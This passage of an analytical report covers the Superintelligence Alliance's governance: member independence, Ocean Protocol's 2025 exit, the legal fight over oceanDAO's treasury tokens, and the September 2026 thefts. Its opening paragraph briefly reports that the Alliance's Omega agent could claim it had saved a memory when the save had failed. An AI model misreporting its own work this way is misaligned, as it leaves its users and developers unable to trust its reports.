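Even if all three premises were true, they would concern who owns and directs an AGI, not whether it behaves as its owners intend. A million people could vote on a goal and still get a system that pursues a different one. In a small example of misbehaviour from CoinMarketCap's November summary, the Alliance's Omega agent could report that it had saved a memory when the save had failed. The developers had to correct the software, and changing who held the tokens would not have fixed the fault.

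Goertzel's proposal to verify code before it runs does address behaviour, but it works best for exact properties, such as a guarantee that a contract never spends more than it holds. Nobody has an equally exact definition of acting in people's interests, and a neural network like ASI-1 Mini does not consist of readable rules that a checker could go through. Voting rights for token holders also do not settle how far people should control such systems at all. According to IT Brief UK's *SingularityNET stories*, Goertzel and the computer scientist Jaron Lanier clashed in January 2026 over whether increasingly autonomous AI might be owed moral consideration or should stay under people's command permanently.

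Developers can register agents freely on Agentverse, but Dey and Viradecha found no way to limit what each hosted agent could access. All the agents under one account shared stored passwords and keys, and the platform kept no permanent record of what the agents did.

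## How independent the members are

The 2024 merger announcement promised separate entities, teams and treasuries, with no fixed duty to collaborate. Whether the members have stayed independent depends on which of five things the word means:

- separate legal existence, so that each member is a company or foundation with its own managers and can sue and be sued
- control of its own treasury, so that the partners cannot decide how a member spends its money
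- a token of its own, with a price and uses that do not depend on FET
- separate technical systems, so that a failure or break-in at one member stays there
- freedom to leave without the partners' permission and without a heavy penalty

The members are clearly separate legal entities. In November 2025 a Fetch.ai company sued Ocean's foundation, and SingularityNET was not among the plaintiffs.

The members differ more in their tokens. Fetch.ai gave up the least, because its own token became the shared one. SingularityNET still has AGIX but uses FET for voting. CUDOS has no blockchain of its own and would probably have to issue a new token if it left. Some of Ocean's old tokens were still in circulation, and in October 2025 Ocean tried to make the token independent again.

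### Ocean's exit

On 9 October 2025 Ocean Protocol Foundation withdrew the directors it had appointed to Superintelligence Alliance Ltd and resigned as a member, effective immediately. According to The Block, it wanted independent funding and a way to reduce the supply of its OCEAN token. It planned to buy and destroy tokens with part of the profits from companies built on its technology.

That plan depended on OCEAN having its own price. As long as anyone could swap OCEAN for FET at the fixed rate, OCEAN's price could hardly fall below the value of that FET, and buyers had little reason to pay more for what was mainly a claim on FET. Ocean therefore also announced that exchanges that had delisted OCEAN could consider relisting it.

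The first replies to Ocean Protocol's withdrawal were mild. The Alliance wrote that "transitions are natural" and that the departure would not affect its core technology. Fetch.ai wrote that the Alliance "was always built on voluntary cooperation". Bankless' *Ocean Protocol Withdraws From Artificial Superintelligence Alliance* reported that both had described the split as amicable. FET fell by about 3.8% on the news.

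The tone stayed mild for only about a day. Bubblemaps (2025), a company that traces how tokens move between wallets, collected the main posts from the dispute. In one of them, dated 10 October, Sheikh wrote that Ocean had left "without any prior warning or discussion" and that a legal process was already in place. The board of Superintelligence Alliance Ltd then announced its preliminary view that Ocean was in "apparent breach" of contractual obligations to Fetch.ai and SingularityNET. It blamed Ocean for a fall in the token's price and for damage to the Alliance's reputation, and it took legal advice on compensation. It also suspended the conversion bridge, which was still open on the day of the exit, until Ocean clarified its intentions.

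The board objected mainly to Ocean's public statements, above all the invitation to exchanges, and did not dispute Ocean's right to resign. Ocean could therefore end its membership with a single notice, but it may have had a separate contractual duty to support the shared token, which could outlast membership. The board did not quote the clause it had in mind, so outsiders cannot judge how strong its claim was.

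The suspension hurt OCEAN holders who had no part in the decision. Holders had converted about 81% of all OCEAN by then, and the owners of the rest could no longer swap. The board took legal advice on one option, letting the community destroy the 110 million unconverted FET. Okoth (2025), in *Ocean Protocol Denies Token Theft Allegations as ASI Alliance Rift Deepens*, quotes Ocean's claim that the founders' Token Merger Agreement obliged Fetch.ai to put 110.9 million FET into the bridge and that Fetch.ai had not done so.

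The two sides were probably talking about the same tokens. At the fixed rate, 110.9 million FET could be exchanged for about 256 million OCEAN, nearly all that remained. If the Alliance destroyed that FET, most of the remaining OCEAN holders could lose the ability to exchange their tokens for FET, while each FET holder would own a slightly larger share of the supply. A vote among FET holders would therefore have let them decide on a measure that benefited them at the expense of OCEAN holders.

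Ocean kept its company, its technology and a tradable token. Ocean Protocol's *The Ocean Token* now gives a permanent cap of about 268 million OCEAN and lists six places to trade it, including Coinbase and Kraken. But Binance halted deposits of OCEAN that October, and Ocean could not undo the conversions, which had turned four-fifths of its original supply into FET. Members are free to resign, but the token merger makes leaving hard, and it gets harder the longer a member stays and the more of its holders convert.

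### The quarrel over the community tokens

The larger dispute was about tokens that Ocean had set aside for its community. They were associated with oceanDAO, which had once handed out grants. A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is supposed to run itself through its members' votes and rules written into software.

The Alliance set out the history in *To the ASI & Ocean Communities*, an open note to both groups of token holders. In May 2023 Ocean reported that 719.1 million OCEAN, 51% of the supply, had gone to a shared wallet "for community incentives" and another 77.8 million to oceanDAO's wallet. Both wallets were multisigs, which release tokens only when several keyholders sign. Ocean also gave up ownership of the token's software contract and could no longer use an owner's powers over it, but this did not restrict what the keyholders did with tokens already in the wallets.

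In the Vision Paper, the three founders described around 700 million OCEAN as intended for community incentives and agreed to keep them for that purpose after the merger. At the fixed rate, these tokens would become about 303 million FET, half of the new FET planned for OCEAN holders. Fetch.ai and SingularityNET had therefore accepted a large increase in the supply of FET on the understanding that about half of Ocean's portion would go to community incentives.

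According to Ocean, the oceanDAO collective set up a Cayman Islands entity called Ocean Expeditions in June 2025 and transferred its assets there. Pon is the entity's sole director and one of several keyholders. On 1 July the collective's 661 million OCEAN was converted into about 286 million FET. That was more than half of all the OCEAN converted by the time Ocean left.

Unchained reported Bubblemaps' finding that, by 14 October, nearly 270 million FET, worth about $120 million, had gone to Binance or to a firm that arranges large private trades. A week later another tracking service, Onchain Lens, reported that a wallet linked to Ocean had sent 16 million more to Binance. If Bubblemaps had not already counted those 16 million, almost the whole 286 million had moved.

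Moving tokens to an exchange usually precedes a sale but doesn't prove one. Ocean put the proceeds at about $22.4 million. At the average price of 44 cents per FET implied by Bubblemaps' figures, that would be only about 50 million tokens, while Fetch.ai and its fellow plaintiffs allege sales of about 263 million. Ocean's and the plaintiffs' figures could both be right only if Ocean Expeditions sold most of the tokens far below the market price, or if Ocean's figure covers only part of the proceeds.

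#### The Alliance's case

The Alliance argues that people who call tokens "community" assets should let the community decide how to use them. In its open note, it asked who had chosen the keyholders, when they would face re-election and what oceanDAO had voted on since its grants programme. It also asked where token holders had approved the conversion and the later sales. It invited Ocean to publish who owns Ocean Expeditions and to join an independent review.

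These are reasonable questions, though the absence of a visible vote does not prove that anyone broke a rule. The documents the Alliance cites set a purpose for the tokens, but the passages it quotes do not require a vote before each transaction. Its argument about purpose is stronger, because a large sale for cash is hard to describe as a community reward unless the cash later pays for rewards.

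Sheikh was blunter, writing on 15 October that in his opinion people would call it a "rug pull" if a standalone project had done the same. In a rug pull, a project's insiders take the money and abandon the holders. On 21 October he offered $250,000 to anyone who could identify oceanDAO's signatories and their connections to Ocean's foundation. He chaired the Alliance but evidently did not know who controlled oceanDAO's wallet, which had received about a tenth of all FET.

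#### Ocean's case

Ocean denied any theft and called Sheikh's statements "false, misleading, and libelous". It posted its main reply, "Ocean Community Tokens are the Property of Ocean Expeditions", on 27 October. Ocean argued that neither oceanDAO nor Ocean Expeditions had signed the Token Merger Agreement, so neither owed the Alliance anything. It also said that Ocean Expeditions held the treasury for the Ocean community's benefit and that the tokens had never belonged to the Alliance. The next day Pon began a series of posts disputing individual accusations, starting with Sheikh's complaint that the treasury had split its FET among 30 wallets.

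According to Hayes, Ocean says it left because Fetch.ai had pressed it to convert all its treasury tokens into FET, which it refused to do because oceanDAO's treasury belonged to an independent third party. Fetch.ai and SingularityNET dispute this account. It is also hard to reconcile with the conversion of the 661 million OCEAN into FET in July, three months before the exit. Both could be true only if Fetch.ai made the demand before then, if the demand concerned other tokens, or if oceanDAO itself chose to make the conversion that Ocean had refused to make on its behalf.

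Ocean defended its conduct as a matter of "sovereign property ownership", but this conflicts with its argument that oceanDAO was a separate body. If oceanDAO was separate, the founders' promise that each foundation would control its own treasury did not cover oceanDAO's tokens. If the tokens were Ocean's, the promise covered them, but so did Ocean's commitment in the Vision Paper to use them for incentives. Ocean's best position is that oceanDAO was separate and that Fetch.ai had no right to tell either body what to do. To support this, Ocean must show that the keyholders acted independently of its foundation, and Pon's place on both sides makes this harder.

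Ocean's side had practical control of its treasury tokens until the end, though the legal position is less clear. Whatever the partners had understood in 2024, they could not stop the conversion or the transfers, and the Alliance had to go outside its own institutions to challenge them.

### From a reported settlement to a lawsuit

On 24 October 2025 the news site Cointelegraph posted that Ocean would return about $120 million in FET to settle the dispute. Three days later Ocean still insisted that the tokens belonged to Ocean Expeditions, and the dispute went to court on 4 November.

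CryptoSlate's *Crypto’s flagship AI project fractures* describes the complaint, which Fetch.ai's company Fetch Compute and three token holders filed in federal court in New York. They want to represent other FET holders in a class action against Ocean's foundation, Ocean Expeditions, oceanDAO, Bruce Pon, Trent McConaghy and Christina Pon, whom the complaint also names as a co-founder.

The plaintiffs allege that the defendants misled holders into believing that oceanDAO was autonomous and that software would distribute its tokens as rewards. They say a small group controlled the tokens, moved them out of the community's reach and sold about 263 million FET, more than 10% of the circulating supply at the time. According to the plaintiffs, this pushed down the price of FET and used up money meant to reward contributors. Their claims include fraud, conspiracy and breach of contract. They want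 the court to award damages, make the defendants surrender any profits and undo the transactions.

Fetch.ai and SingularityNET complained together through the Alliance's board, but only Fetch.ai's side then went to court. Goertzel said Ocean's recent actions had "very unpleasantly surprised" him but that he would leave the legal matters to the lawyers. Ocean's lawyer, Preston Byrne, called the case "a very strange lawsuit" that seemed designed for social media, and promised a vigorous response.

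The plaintiffs' case depends on how much independence oceanDAO had. Ocean argues that oceanDAO was a separate body that had signed nothing. CryptoSlate notes that US courts have treated DAOs as unincorporated associations when they could identify the people in control. If the judge took that view, oceanDAO's name and its Cayman successor might do little to protect the people behind the wallet. The plaintiffs would still have to show that the sales caused their losses. The sales, the exit and the public quarrel overlapped, and any of them could have lowered the price.

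The court has not yet settled any of this, and the allegations against Ocean remain unproven. Law360's *Fetch Compute, Inc. et al v. Pon et al* (2025) lists the case before Judge Dale E. Ho. The latest step it reports came on 25 February 2026, when the founders and an associated organisation argued that the court had no jurisdiction over defendants based in Romania and Germany, or over the decentralised organisation. If they win that argument, the New York case could end without a decision about who owned the tokens.

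### The thefts of September 2026

On the weekend of 19 and 20 September 2026, an attacker stole from Fetch.ai, SingularityNET and NuNet, a computing project in the Alliance's wider ecosystem. *$2M stolen in triple attack on Fetch.ai, NuNet, and SingularityNET* (Toon, 2026) put the attacker's realised profit at about $2.25 million. Rekt, a site that covers cryptocurrency thefts, traced $2.29 million before costs.

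More than half of the profit came from Fetch.ai. The attacker took 8.7 million FET from its bridge and sold them for about $1.2 million. The attacker also created large numbers of counterfeit tokens, but these brought in only about $420,000 because few people would buy them. Half a billion CGV, the token of the Cogito project, sold for $30 in total. Another $289,575 came from a payroll contract.

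Reports of the number of counterfeit tokens differ widely:

| Token | Toon's count | PeckShield's count |
|---|---|---|
| AGIX (SingularityNET) | 900 million | 260 million |
| WMTx (World Mobile Chain) | 500 million | 53.8 million |
| CGV (Cogito) | 500 million | Not given |
| NTX (NuNet) | 400 million | Not given |

PeckShield, a blockchain security company, posted its figures on 20 September, a day before Toon wrote, and counted tokens created on the Ethereum blockchain. Either fact might explain the gap. PeckShield also valued the attacker's remaining holdings at almost $17 million, but $14.4 million of that was nearly 200 million AGIX at the quoted price. The attacker could not have sold that many at that price, as the $30 received for half a billion CGV suggests.

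The thefts are most relevant to whether the members have separate technical systems and, judging by their products, they appear to. In July 2026 Hayes described the members' development as "siloed", with Fetch.ai's agents written in Python, a common language, and SingularityNET's work in MeTTa. The Alliance had also said that losing Ocean, after more than a year of joint work on integration, would not affect its core technology.

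Their security was more closely linked. According to Toon's summary of findings by the blockchain analysis company Bitquery, the attacker first emptied 16 wallets, four of which Bitquery had already labelled as belonging to SingularityNET or NuNet staff. Toon took this as a sign of widespread access to the companies' connected infrastructure. White went further in *Single attacker steals $2.25 million from three crypto projects*, writing that the 16 wallets spanned all three companies. The four labels support a link between SingularityNET and NuNet, but do not by themselves connect either to Fetch.ai.

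The evidence for a link with Fetch.ai is more circumstantial. The same attacker drained Fetch.ai's bridge and created counterfeit NuNet tokens at almost the same time, and Rekt reported that the attacker had got into SingularityNET's cloud infrastructure. A shared weakness would explain this, but the attacker could also have broken into the two companies separately. World Mobile Chain and Cogito don't belong to the Alliance, but they suffered too because the attacker could create their tokens through SingularityNET's bridge.

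The counterfeited tokens collapsed in price. FET fell by 5% after the sale, so holders throughout the Alliance bore some of the loss, including former CUDOS holders, whose own project was not among the reported victims. Toon quoted no response from Fetch.ai, SingularityNET or NuNet. On 21 September, Toon reported Bitquery's warning that most of the keys that authorise transactions had still not changed.
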